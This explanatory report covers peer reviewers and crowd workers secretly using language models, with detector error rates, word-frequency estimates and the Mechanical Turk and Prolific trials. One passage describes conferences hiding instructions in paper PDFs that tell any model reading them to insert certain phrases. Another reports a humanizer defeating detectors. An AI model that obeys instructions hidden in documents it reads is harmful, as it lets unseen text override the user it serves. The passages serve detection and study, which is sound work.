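# Peer reviewers and crowd annotators who secretly hand their judgments to language models

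## What reviewers and annotators are asked for, and how hidden model use is measured

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Crowd annotation is paid online work in which people label, rate or write short texts, mostly so that others can train or test software on the results. Those who rely on these human judgments cannot easily see how they were made. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, reviewers and annotators have been able to paste the material into a large language model (LLM), which writes text in response to a prompt, and submit the output as their own work, and some do this, often without saying so.

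Researchers disagree about how many reviewers and annotators secretly hand their judgments to language models. Secret use is hard to count, and "using a model" can mean anything from correcting punctuation to letting the model make the judgment. Much of the evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, which are large, publish their rules and in some cases publish their reviews.

### How a machine-learning conference reviews a paper

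Computer scientists publish much of their finished work at conferences, which review full papers and can be as prestigious as journals. One of the largest is the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers. In the main track, reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers, or just under four per paper and a little over five per reviewer.

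ICML gave those reviewers four weeks. Each had to summarise the paper, set out its strengths and weaknesses, and rate its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also had to give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A reviewer who picks a confidence score of 3, "fairly confident", also accepts the statement that "Math/other details were not carefully checked." Some reviewers who use no model therefore report that they checked the paper only in part.

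The authors then reply in a rebuttal, the reviewer responds, and the authors can reply once more. Reviewers and the area chair discuss the paper in private, and the area chair writes a summary judgment (the meta-review) and recommends a decision. The program chairs, who run the process, decide the final list of accepted papers with help from senior area chairs. ICML 2026 accepted 26.6% of submissions.

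The conference wants an expert's opinion on two matters, which the program chairs of another large venue, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), call correctness and significance. The chairs argue that correctness is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, while significance is a matter of the field's collective taste. A reviewer short of time can skimp on assessing either.

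### More papers than experts

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year. AAAI later put the number at nearly 26,000 in a post. ICLR counted 19,525 submissions for 2026. The only figure in circulation for ICLR 2027 is unofficial. Hiemstra (2026) shared a screenshot on Mastodon of a table listing 55,972 submissions and remarked that this exceeded all earlier years of the conference combined.

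More submissions don't always mean more papers per reviewer. AAAI roughly tripled its program committee, to 28,000 people, while its submissions doubled. Experienced reviewers are harder to find. In a field with many more newcomers than experts, a conference can fill its reviewer list only by recruiting less experienced people, and the ICLR chairs point out that beginners may miss common mistakes in experimental design or misjudge what is new. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author involved in reviewing.

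Conferences now require some authors, called reciprocal reviewers, to review other people's papers in return for having their own submissions considered. ICLR's 2027 rules require anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers, and the conference may reject the submissions of those who do not finish. Many reviewers therefore did not volunteer, and they work against a deadline with their own papers at stake.

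### How crowd annotation works

On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a requester (often a research group or company) posts a batch of small tasks with a price for each. A worker might mark whether a sentence is hostile, summarize an abstract in a few lines, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. The requester pays for each accepted task and usually sees little of the worker beyond the answer.

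Single answers are noisy, so requesters commonly collect several for the same item and take the majority or the average. They also slip in items whose answer they already know and turn away workers who miss too many. The combined answer becomes the gold label, which developers treat as correct when they train a model on the data or score a model against it. Some annotation work also shapes everyday chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Verma explains that annotators indicate which of several model responses they prefer, and developers tune the model on those preferences.

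Known-answer items were used to catch workers who click at random. They are probably poor at catching workers who consult a capable model, because the model will also get the easy items right.

### Why both groups gain by saving time

Workers paid by the task earn more per hour the faster they finish. At one dollar a task, a worker earns six dollars an hour if each task takes ten minutes and thirty if it takes two. Nothing else the worker can do raises hourly pay as much, and a fluent machine answer is less likely to be rejected than a hurried human one.

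Graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing, and almost none of them are paid for it, so there is no wage to raise. The time they spend comes out of their own research. There are some rewards, such as the free registration ICML gave its top-rated reviewers. But a missing review is easier to spot than a shallow one, so the pressure is mostly to submit something. ICML reviewers who told Kim and colleagues that some of their own model use had been inappropriate or borderline commonly cited workload, time pressure and uncertainty about what was acceptable.

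### From polishing to judging

Model use comes in steps, and they differ in how much of the judgment the person gives away.

| Step | The person brings | The model adds | Whose judgment is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | A finished text | Grammar and wording | The person's |
| Understanding | Questions about the material | Explanations, background, related work | The person's, if they also read the original |
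| Expanding notes | A list of points | Reasons, detail, most of the words | Shared |
| Drafting | The paper or task, perhaps a leaning | The points as well as the words | Mostly the model's |
| Judging | The paper or task | Strengths, weaknesses, a score or a label | The model's |

Reviewers and annotators can delegate their judgment to a model without submitting any text it wrote. A reviewer can ask a model for a paper's three worst flaws, agree with them, and write the review by hand. An annotator can ask a model which of two answers is better and then click a button, producing no text at all.

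*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) allowed one group of reviewers to use models for help with understanding papers and polishing text, but not for assessment, so they were told not to ask about strengths and weaknesses. It also ruled out summarisation, on the ground that this conflicted with keeping the assessment human. Summarising a paper involves judging what is important in it, and a reviewer who reads only a model's summary has accepted that judgment.

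ICML's rules did not explicitly address the awkward case in which a model expands a reviewer's notes into a full review. To build a test set for detectors, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, extracted the key points from human reviews and had models expand them into full reviews, with access to the paper. The key points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679. The human chose what to criticize, but the model supplied about three quarters of the words, including much of the argument that an area chair would weigh.

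Saha and colleagues found that language models told to improve a review's grammar and clarity sometimes added new content. This happened more often when the prompt included the paper, lacked an explicit instruction to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. A reviewer who meant only to fix their English could therefore unknowingly submit criticisms they never had.

### When use counts as covert

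Model use is covert when a person does not disclose it where disclosure is expected, or when it breaks a rule they accepted, regardless of how much of the judgment they left to the model. ICLR required its 2026 reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, so a reviewer who ran a review through ChatGPT for grammar and did not disclose it was a covert user, even if every opinion in the review was their own. The same use would have broken no rule under ICML's permissive policy.

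ICML reviewers also had to affirm on the review form that they had followed their assigned policy, so a reviewer who broke it would also be making a false statement. ICML area chairs received no specific guidance on models. An area chair who had a model combine four reviews into a meta-review may have delegated a good deal, but without such guidance it is hard to call that a violation.

The rules are less clear in crowd work, where task instructions may not mention models at all. In that case, whether model use counts as covert depends on what the requester is evidently paying for. A worker asked for their own opinion, or for text that will serve as a sample of human writing, has little reason to think a chatbot's answer is acceptable.

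### Four ways of measuring it

Detectors are the most common instrument. A detector is software that classifies a text as human-written, machine-written or mixed. Some open-source detectors compute how predictable the text is to a language model, since machine prose tends to be more predictable than human prose. Commercial ones such as Pangram and GPTZero learn from large collections of human writing paired with machine-written counterparts. Saha and colleagues tested both kinds on 50,156 reviews. The human ones came from 2013 to 2017, before ChatGPT existed, and the rest were polished, expanded or wholly generated versions that the researchers made with various models. On the harder part of the set, with newer models and more varied prompts, the commercial detectors labelled these shares as "AI":

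| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human, no help | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Human, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded by a model from human points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Generated with an elaborate prompt | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Generated with a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |

These detectors are good at distinguishing unaided human text from wholly generated text, though their training data may have included the old reviews, which would make the results in the top row look better than they should. Fast-DetectGPT, the best open-source detector in the test, found only about 70% of the fully generated reviews. The main problem is false accusations against reviewers who only polished their text, shown in the middle of the table. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate would mean about 2,250 such accusations if all the reviews were polished and none generated.

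Reviewers can also evade detectors. Saha and colleagues ran fully generated reviews through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites machine text to pass as human. The share that Pangram labelled "AI" fell from 100% to 44.6%, with another 48.2% labelled "Mixed". GPTZero still labelled 86.7% of them "AI", but it also gave that label to 65.6% of humanized *polished* reviews, so a reviewer who had only fixed their grammar would have raised their chance of being flagged by humanizing the text. No text detector can identify a judgment that a person took from a model and then wrote out in their own words.

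Corpus statistics estimate how much of a body of text is machine-made, without classifying individual texts. The researcher measures word frequencies in writing known to be human and in writing known to be machine-made, then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the whole body of text. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of machine sentences. If it appears in 1.8% of the sentences from this year's reviews, the machine share is (1.8 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 20%. Real studies do this with many words at once. The method can work well even when no single review is classifiable, but it cannot identify which reviewers used a model. The estimate also drifts if people pick up words that models use often, or if the models' word use changes, because the reference samples no longer match current writing. The result is a share of text, so it may reflect a few reviewers generating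 everything or many reviewers generating a little.

Conference organisers can detect some model use by hiding an instruction in a paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that tells any model reading the file to put certain phrases in its review. ICML did this in 2026 for papers whose reviewers had agreed to use no models. A well-chosen phrase almost never appears by chance, so finding one is strong evidence that the reviewer used a model. Not finding one is very weak evidence that the reviewer didn't, because the reviewer may have pasted only part of the text, deleted the phrases, or used the model only to understand the paper, and the model may have ignored the instruction or reported it. The number of reviews containing the phrases is therefore best read as a lower bound on model use.

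Of the four methods, only anonymous surveys can reveal use that leaves no trace in the text. They can also ask what the person used the model for. But the people who answer may not be representative or candid. The survey after ICML 2026 drew 1,486 valid responses from a committee of nearly 20,000. Of the reviewers who answered the question about awards, 41% had the conference's top award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. The organisers had also excluded the people they had already caught. Nearly one in ten of the reviewers who answered the policy question was unsure which rule had applied to them. Before the conference, Agarwal and colleagues contacted 500 past reviewers to ask whether they would obey a ban. Seventy-four replied, and the researchers advised taking the answers "with a giant grain of salt".

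The four methods also count different things: texts that look machine-written, the proportion of sentences attributed to models, reviews that repeat a planted phrase, and people who admit to using a model. So two studies of the same conference can report very different percentages and both be correct.

### Correcting a detector's count

A detector's raw count needs adjusting before it can serve as an estimate. Two error rates matter: the false positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector flags, and the false negative rate, the share of machine texts that it misses. The flagged pile contains the machine texts it caught plus the human texts it flagged by mistake:

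flagged share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. If a detector flags 20% of reviews, with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 25%, the true share of machine-written reviews is (0.20 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.25) = 0.18 / 0.73, or about 25%. Out of 1,000 reviews, about 247 would be machine-written. The detector would catch 185 of those and wrongly flag 15 of the 753 human-written ones, for a total of 200 flags. The raw count is too low because the 62 misses outnumber the 15 false positives.

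When machine text is rare, errors in the false positive rate matter more. If the same detector flags only 3% of texts and its false positive rate is 2%, the corrected share is 1.4%. If the false positive rate is really 3%, the corrected share is zero. A low estimate is therefore only as reliable as the researcher's knowledge of the false positive rate, which varies. Pangram wrongly labelled 0.5% of the human reviews that GPT-5 had polished and 5.5% of those that a Qwen model had polished.

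Estimating how many reviews are machine-generated and accusing individual reviewers also call for different detector settings. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) describes running two detectors on every review and alerting area chairs only when both flagged a review as entirely machine-generated. Requiring both to agree reduces false positives but misses more machine-generated text. That trade-off is sensible when questioning a colleague's conduct, but the number of alerts will underestimate how many reviews were machine-generated unless someone corrects for the extra misses.

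More fundamentally, the formula assumes that every review is either purely human or purely generated. Suppose models wrote 10% of a conference's reviews from scratch, expanded human notes into another 15% and polished 40%, while the remaining 35% had no help. With the error rates that Saha and colleagues measured, Pangram would label about 25% of all reviews "AI". Applying the formula with Pangram's near-perfect scores on purely human and purely generated text would barely change that figure, which is two and a half times the share that models wrote from scratch. Whether 25% is correct depends on whether reviews expanded from human notes should count as machine-written, which the formula cannot determine.

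## 2023: the first measurements among crowd workers

Around 1 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West of EPFL paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, then tried to identify which summaries a language model had written. They estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that workers had used a model for 33–46% of the summaries. The title plays on "artificial artificial intelligence", Jeff Bezos's phrase for Mechanical Turk, where people supplied answers that seemed to come from a computer.

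### The task and the detector

Horta Ribeiro and West had helped devise the task for a 2019 experiment on how information is lost as people pass it along. Workers summarised 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and other workers then summarised the summaries. The 2023 version kept only the first step. A worker read about 400 words on a subject such as vaccination or nutrition, wrote a summary of at least 100 words, and earned one dollar.

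The researchers picked this task because it is tedious for people but easy for a chatbot. It also requires human text, because its purpose is to study how people lose information when they summarize. The 2019 summaries, written before ChatGPT existed, provided examples of what Mechanical Turk workers write unaided.

Forty-four workers sent in 48 summaries, and the researchers dropped two duplicates, leaving 46. Nearly every worker wrote only one summary, so the share of summaries written with a language model is roughly the share of workers who used one.

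General-purpose detectors did badly on such short texts. GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained a classifier for this one task. They used the 16 abstracts and 128 of the old summaries as human examples, and 320 summaries written by ChatGPT as machine examples. They prompted ChatGPT with the instructions given to workers, because many workers had copied those instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of the texts held back for testing, and on 97% when those texts came from abstracts it had not been trained on. ChatGPT's summaries were evidently similar enough for a small model to learn the pattern.

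A script on the task page also recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. The classifier never used these records, so they serve as a separate check on it. Workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries and typed the other five entirely in the box. The classifier labelled those five as human-written.

Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers pasted in parts of the abstract and rearranged them. So Veselovsky and colleagues measured the longest stretch of text that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries, that stretch was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, and the classifier flagged ten of them. These workers had pasted text that mostly came from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot, though a few may have drafted in a word processor.

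### Why the estimate is a range

The two ends of the range come from applying two thresholds to the same classifier, which gives each summary a probability of being machine-written. With the threshold at 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries counted as machine-written (46%), and at 98%, 15 did (33%).

The 33–46% range reflects the choice of classifier threshold, not a margin of error, and the real uncertainty is wider. With only 46 summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 61% at the lower threshold and from 20% to 45% at the stricter one. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the classifier did worse on new text than in testing. The five typed summaries are weak evidence against that possibility, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human texts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the five.

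I would still call the main finding solid. The classifier and the paste records agree, and even the lower bound of the stricter interval is a fifth of the summaries. But the finding covers only one task, which suited models unusually well, and it gives no rate for workers who label images or rate chatbot answers. The researchers said they were unsure how far the result would generalise. Yet they also concluded that machines already produced crowdsourced text "to a large extent", which 46 summaries of medical abstracts can't establish.

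The instructions did not mention models either. They called for a careful reading and a high-quality summary, so a worker who submitted a summary written by ChatGPT broke no stated rule.

### The repeat on Prolific

In July 2023 the three researchers ran the task again on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, together with a colleague from Microsoft Research and two from Prolific itself. *Communications of the ACM* published the results in February 2025. For the first of its two studies, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, give a sample of 161 workers, who again received no instruction about models. (The article's own methods note has 168 summaries, as does the 2023 preprint by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. The percentages probably rest on 168, since 56 out of 168 is exactly the reported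 33.3% and no whole number out of 161 is.)

Counting every summary above the 50% threshold put the share written with language models at 33.3%. Averaging the classifier's probabilities gave 35.2%, and correcting the count for its known error rates gave 35.4%. GPTZero, run on the same summaries, gave 28.5%. The preprint's abstract gives "around 30%", which seems about right.

The paste records again agreed with the classifier, though less closely. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the rest. Some of that 9% may have come from workers who retyped a chatbot's answer. If all of it was error, the classifier wrongly flagged far more human text than it had in testing, and the corrected share would fall to about 28%.

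### Asking workers not to, and making it harder

Later that month the team randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the task, about 80 to each. Some workers saw no request about using AI. Others saw an indirect request to summarise the abstract "in your own words", or a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring for it. Within each of these three groups, some workers faced no obstacle to copying the text, some saw the abstract as an image whose text they could not copy, and some found copying and pasting disabled.

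The classifier's estimates of model use were:

| Request | No hurdle | Abstract as an image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the direct request with a hurdle (the image or disabled copy and paste) cut use by 42 or 43%, and no other condition came close to halving it. Averaged across the table, the image lowered use by nearly 8 percentage points, disabling copy and paste by 7, and the direct request by 6. The indirect request lowered it by about 2 points, which could easily be chance.

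After the task, the researchers asked workers whether they had used AI, promising that the answer would not affect their pay or account. Among workers who were neither asked to avoid AI nor hindered from using it, 15.8% said yes. Among those who were only asked directly not to use it, 3.0% said yes, although the classifier's estimate of AI use was nearly the same. The groups were small, but the request seems to have reduced candour more than AI use. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that strict measures may make workers less willing to admit using AI.

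The team also found 31 workers who had almost certainly used a model. They had either finished faster than a very quick reader and typist could, or pasted in text with the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added when text was copied. Only 11 of them admitted it.

When the instructions forbade AI and the page blocked pasting, 9.1% of workers still said they had used it. Their admissions are evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on the classifier, whose 15.8% estimate for the same group may include human summaries flagged by mistake.

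The hurdles seem to have helped mainly by removing the time saved by using a model. Workers who admitted using one finished in 21.9% less time than the others, but the researchers found no significant saving wherever a hurdle was in place. Hurdles can also stop working as models gain new abilities. Showing the abstract as an image became easy to get around in September 2023, two months after the trial, when OpenAI let ChatGPT accept images and workers could upload a screenshot. Disabling paste also destroys the paste records that would help a requester find workers who still use a model. It may not improve the answers either. When Xu and Malkin (2026) blocked pasting in a Mechanical Turk survey for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 29.4% of the responses were one-word or irrelevant answers of little use.

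Prolific now bases advice to requesters on this trial but gets some of it wrong. In *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, it says that explicit instructions with reasons reduced LLM use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Those figures count only the near-certain cases, which the researchers meant as a lower bound, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial's direct request gave a warning but no reason. Prolific also attributes the near-halving of LLM use to combining the image and the paste block, which the trial never tested together.

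### Good summaries that resemble one another

By one measure, the summaries that the classifier attributed to models were better than those it attributed to people. The researchers had marked the essential words in each abstract, which described who took part, what the treatment was and what happened. Summaries classified as machine-written kept 40.1% of these words, and those classified as human-written kept 31.2%. The measure favours copying whole phrases from the abstract, which was more common in the human summaries, so the models' real advantage may have been larger.

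The summaries labelled as machine-written were also much more alike than those labelled as human. The researchers compared summaries of the same abstract by the longest sequence of words each pair shared, allowing for gaps. On a scale where identical texts score 100%, the machine-labelled summaries averaged 45.6% and the human-labelled ones 27.1%. Some of this difference comes from the classifier itself, because one trained to spot ChatGPT's habits will pick out texts that share them. But Xu and Malkin found the same pattern in survey answers after identifying likely model users mainly by their copying and pasting.

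Telling workers directly not to use models lowered the share of essential words in their summaries by 5.8%. The drop was about as large among the summaries that the classifier considered human, so the loss of good machine summaries does not seem to explain it. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that workers who had just read a warning about AI became reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract. If so, part of the drop occurred because the measure does not count good paraphrases.

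Whether workers' use of a model is a problem depends on what the requester is paying for. A requester who needs a clear summary of each abstract may be better off if workers use a model, and better off still prompting the model directly and saving the workers' fee. For a requester who wants to know how people read or what they think, the problem is worse than a few bad answers. The machine answers are fluent, keep the main facts, and will probably score higher than human ones on a quality check, but several of them together carry little more information than one. If a requester collects five answers per item and 30% of workers use the same model, at least two of the five answers will come from that model on nearly half of the items.

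The loss is greatest for unusual answers, which are often the reason a requester asks many people. In opinion research, a requester could also mistake a model's bias for public opinion. The researchers give the example of attitudes to climate change, where earlier work found that models' answers lean pro-environmental and are closer to the views of wealthy liberals.

In the trial, asking workers not to use language models and making the models harder to use reduced their use but did not make the summaries measurably more varied. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a drop from 28% to 16% machine text changes only about one summary in eight. A requester who needs varied summaries should therefore not assume that an instruction against using models is enough to get them.

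### The workers' side

Veselovsky and colleagues paid one dollar per summary, assuming that each would take about four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. Four minutes is quick for reading 400 words of medical prose and writing 100 more, and slower workers earned less per hour. Mechanical Turk classes its workers as independent contractors, so no minimum wage applies. Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), a report that workers and academics compiled in the same month as the first study, cites survey work in which 37% of Mechanical Turk workers said the platform was their primary source of income. Turkopticon is a worker-led advocacy group, and its accounts come from people with grievances, but the platform rules they describe are not in dispute.

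The most important of those rules is that requesters can refuse to pay for work for any reason (Silberman and Irani, 2016, *Operating an Employer Reputation System*). A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, which requesters use to decide who may see their tasks. Xu and Malkin, for example, admitted only workers with ratings above 98%. One worker told Turkopticon that a single requester had rejected 57 tasks and never replied to questions about why. The rejections lowered the worker's rating to 96%. With 57 rejections, a worker needs more than 5,600 approved tasks to get back to 99%.

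Requesters sometimes reject every submission in a batch, which leaves careful workers with the same ratings as careless ones. Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* describes a requester with a good record who posted a batch of more than 75,000 tasks, then rejected all the submissions without comment. Before the first study came out, Turkopticon complained in *Beware the Hype* that when results disappoint, requesters tend to assume that workers "must be bots" instead of looking at how they designed the task.

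Suspected AI use gives requesters another reason to reject work, and the 2023 data show how easily they could reject the wrong person's. Six of the 46 summaries on Mechanical Turk fell between the classifier's two thresholds, so if the classifier had decided payment, those six workers' pay would have depended on a setting they could not see. Pasting would have been an even worse test, because the classifier labelled 31 summaries human at the stricter threshold, and the workers who submitted 26 of those had pasted something. The researchers used their records only to estimate a total, and they tracked activity only on the task page because they thought broader tracking could invade workers' privacy.

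Prolific has stricter rules on rejecting work than Mechanical Turk. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* tells requesters that suspicion alone does not justify a rejection, and that they should normally pay the person and leave the answer out of the analysis. They may reject an answer when Prolific's own software reports a clear case and a brief manual review confirms it. In Prolific's tests, 98.7% of that software's flags for chatbot use were correct. Prolific tells people who are wrongly flagged to message the researcher first and then its support team. For Mechanical Turk, Turkopticon's *End the Harm of Mass Rejections* makes the more modest request that Amazon count only the first ten or so rejections a day against a worker's rating when a requester rejects all of that worker's tasks.

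## 2024: how much of ICLR's reviewing was machine-written, and whether it changed decisions

Researchers looked next at peer review. ICLR suited them because it publishes every review, including those of papers it rejects, and because OpenAI released ChatGPT between two of its review rounds, on 30 November 2022. Reviewers submitted their ICLR 2023 reviews a few weeks before the release and wrote the roughly 28,000 reviews for ICLR 2024 in autumn 2023.

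Two teams published analyses of those reviews in the spring of 2024. One, mostly at Stanford, estimated what share of the sentences a model had written. The other, which included Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West from the crowd-work studies, counted reviews that involved a model and examined whether model use had changed which papers ICLR accepted. Neither team checked whether reviewers had disclosed using a model, so their figures don't separate secret use from disclosed use.

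### Estimating a share without judging any single review

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) used shifts in word frequency to estimate how much of the text in ICLR 2024 reviews came from a language model. "Meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as in earlier reviews, "intricate" 11 times and "commendable" 10 times.

They had good reason not to classify reviews one at a time. Liang (2026) reports in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* that seven then widely used detectors labelled more than half of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many ICLR reviewers are not native speakers. Detectors also did badly on single sentences from reviews. One labelled over 99% of them machine-written whatever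 the true share, and another labelled 0.2%.

The method has five steps:

1. Collect reviews that people certainly wrote. Liang and colleagues used about 40,000 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022.
2. Make machine reviews to compare them with. The team gave GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, the text of papers and the headings of the review form, and asked for a review.
3. For each adjective *t*, work out the share of human sentences that contain it, p(t), and the share of machine sentences that contain it, q(t). The team used only adjectives because they gave the steadiest results, and dropped technical ones.
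4. Use these shares to calculate how probable a whole sentence *x* is if a person wrote it. That probability, P(x), is the product of p(t) for every listed adjective in the sentence and 1 − p(t) for every listed adjective that is absent. Q(x) is the same product with q(t), for a machine.
5. Treat the new reviews as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, in which α is the machine share, and find the α that makes the sentences in them most probable.

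The fifth step is maximum-likelihood estimation. In symbols, α is the value that maximises

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences. The fourth step assumes that adjectives occur independently of one another, which is false but makes the calculation possible.

### The calculation with one word

Suppose that a word appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 2% of machine sentences. These figures are invented. Of 100,000 sentences in the new reviews, 300 contain the word, or 0.3%. With only one word to consider, the formula becomes

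L(α) = 300 × log(0.001 + 0.019α) + 99,700 × log(0.999 − 0.019α)

This is largest when the rate that the mixture predicts equals the rate in the reviews:

0.001 + 0.019α = 0.003, so α = 0.002 / 0.019, or about 10.5%.

The word would still be a poor basis for accusing anyone. People wrote about 90 of the 300 sentences that contain it, so an accuser who relied on it would be wrong about three times in ten. They would also miss the 98% of machine-written sentences that don't contain it.

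The estimate also needs a lot of text. In 100,000 sentences, chance would typically move the count of 300 by about 17 either way, which changes α by less than a percentage point. In 1,000 sentences, the expected count is only three, and a count of one would give an α of zero while a count of five would give 21%. Using many adjectives at once reduces this noise, but a single review is still a small sample, averaging 26 sentences at these conferences.

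Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of pre-ChatGPT reviews and machine-written ones, with the machine-written share set at known levels from 0% to 25%. For ICLR, the estimates were never off by more than 1.8 percentage points. They were slightly high when there was little machine text (1.6% when the true share was zero) and slightly low when there was a lot. When the true share was 10%, the estimate was 10.5%.

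### Results by venue

The team applied the method to 15 journals in the *Nature* family and to four conferences: ICLR, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), CoRL (on robot learning) and EMNLP (on language processing). The last column gives the results when the researchers used adverbs, verbs or nouns instead of adjectives.

| Venue | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | After, with other kinds of word |
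|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% (2023) | 10.6% (2024) | 9.1–13.5% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% (2022) | 9.1% (2023) | 7.8–11.2% |
| CoRL | 2.4% (2022) | 6.5% (2023) | 8.2–12.4% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% (2023) | 11.7–25.5% |
| *Nature* journals | 1.0% (2022) | 1.6% (2023) | not tested |

The jump at the machine-learning conferences is far larger than the method's error. The published margin of ±0.2 points for ICLR understates the uncertainty about its size, because it covers only chance variation between sentences, not the choice of words or reference model. When the researchers generated their reference reviews with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, the estimate for ICLR 2024 rose to 16.3%. Part of this increase is error, since the GPT-3.5 version also gave 14.7% for a mixture that contained 10% GPT-4 text. But the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 in 2023, and if most reviewers used it, the true share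 was probably closer to 15% than 10%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that EMNLP's figure may be high because its reviewers were familiar with language models early. The conference had no earlier public reviews to use as a baseline, and its estimate varies the most with the kind of word analyzed.

Reviewers in biology and medicine probably did take up ChatGPT more slowly than machine-learning researchers, but the data from the *Nature* journals cannot establish that almost none of them used it in 2023. The researchers dated these reviews by when the journal accepted the paper, which can be many months after the first review, so some reviews in the "after" group must predate ChatGPT. The journals also publish reviews only for papers they accept.

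Within ICLR, the estimated share of machine-written sentences ranged from 5.0% in reviews of papers on causal reasoning to 20.9% in reviews of papers on datasets and benchmarks. Reviews in mathematical fields such as optimisation and learning theory were near the low end of this range. These differences matter when comparing the acceptance rates of papers that did and did not receive an assisted review.

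### Did reviewers only fix their grammar?

Even if every ICLR 2024 reviewer had used ChatGPT to correct their English, which would be nothing to worry about, this would account for less than one point of the nine-point rise in the estimate. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT proofread reviews from before its release and then ran the method on the results. The estimate rose from 1.5% to 2.2% for ICLR reviews, and the change was about as small for the other two conferences tested.

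The test covers only careful proofreading, because the prompt told the model to change as little as possible. Real reviewers may have asked for looser edits, such as making a review sound more professional. Those edits can replace most of a sentence's words without changing the opinion it expresses, and because the method counts words, it could treat them as machine writing.

In a second test, the researchers reduced old reviews to outlines, had the model expand the outlines into full reviews, and mixed these with human ones. When 10% of the mixture was expanded text, the estimate was 10.6%. The method therefore counts a review the same way whether the model expanded a person's outline or wrote it from scratch. Liang and colleagues say they do not believe that many reviewers were generating entire reviews, and they consider expanded notes a plausible explanation for much of what they found.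 About a tenth of ICLR's review text was in a model's words, but their data cannot show how much of the judgment was also the model's.

### Late, unsure and silent reviewers

Liang and colleagues also divided the reviews into groups and estimated α for each. At ICLR 2024 the results were:

| Reviews with more machine text | Share | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted in the last three days before the deadline | 11.3% | Submitted earlier | 8.8% |
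| Reviewer's confidence 1 or 2 out of 5 | 13.2% | Confidence 3 or more | 10.7% |
| No citation (no "et al." in the text) | 12.8% | At least one citation | 6.5% |
| Reviewer never replied in the discussion | 13.3% | Four or more replies | 3.6% |
| Most like the paper's other reviews | 13.1% | Least like them | 7.2% |

The deadline pattern appeared at all four conferences, but the confidence pattern was clear only at ICLR and NeurIPS. At the other two, the difference was within the margin of error.

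These comparisons can't show that time pressure drove reviewers to ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT then made them careless, because the reviewers sorted themselves into the groups. People who leave a review until the last day may differ from punctual colleagues in many ways, including how they feel about chatbots. A reviewer assigned an unfamiliar paper might consult a model because they lack confidence, or might report low confidence because they used a model for some of the work. Someone who never replies to authors may have taken on too many papers, and might have been just as silent and cited just as little in 2022. Liang and colleagues say they have no evidence of what these reviewers would have done without ChatGPT.

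The deadline effect is only 2.5 points, and reviewers who submitted early still had 8.8% machine text, so a last-minute rush explains little of the total. Silence after the rebuttal is a much stronger marker of machine text. Some of these reviewers may have delegated their judgment, since it is difficult to judge an author's answer to a criticism that someone else came up with, but overworked reviewers would leave the same pattern.

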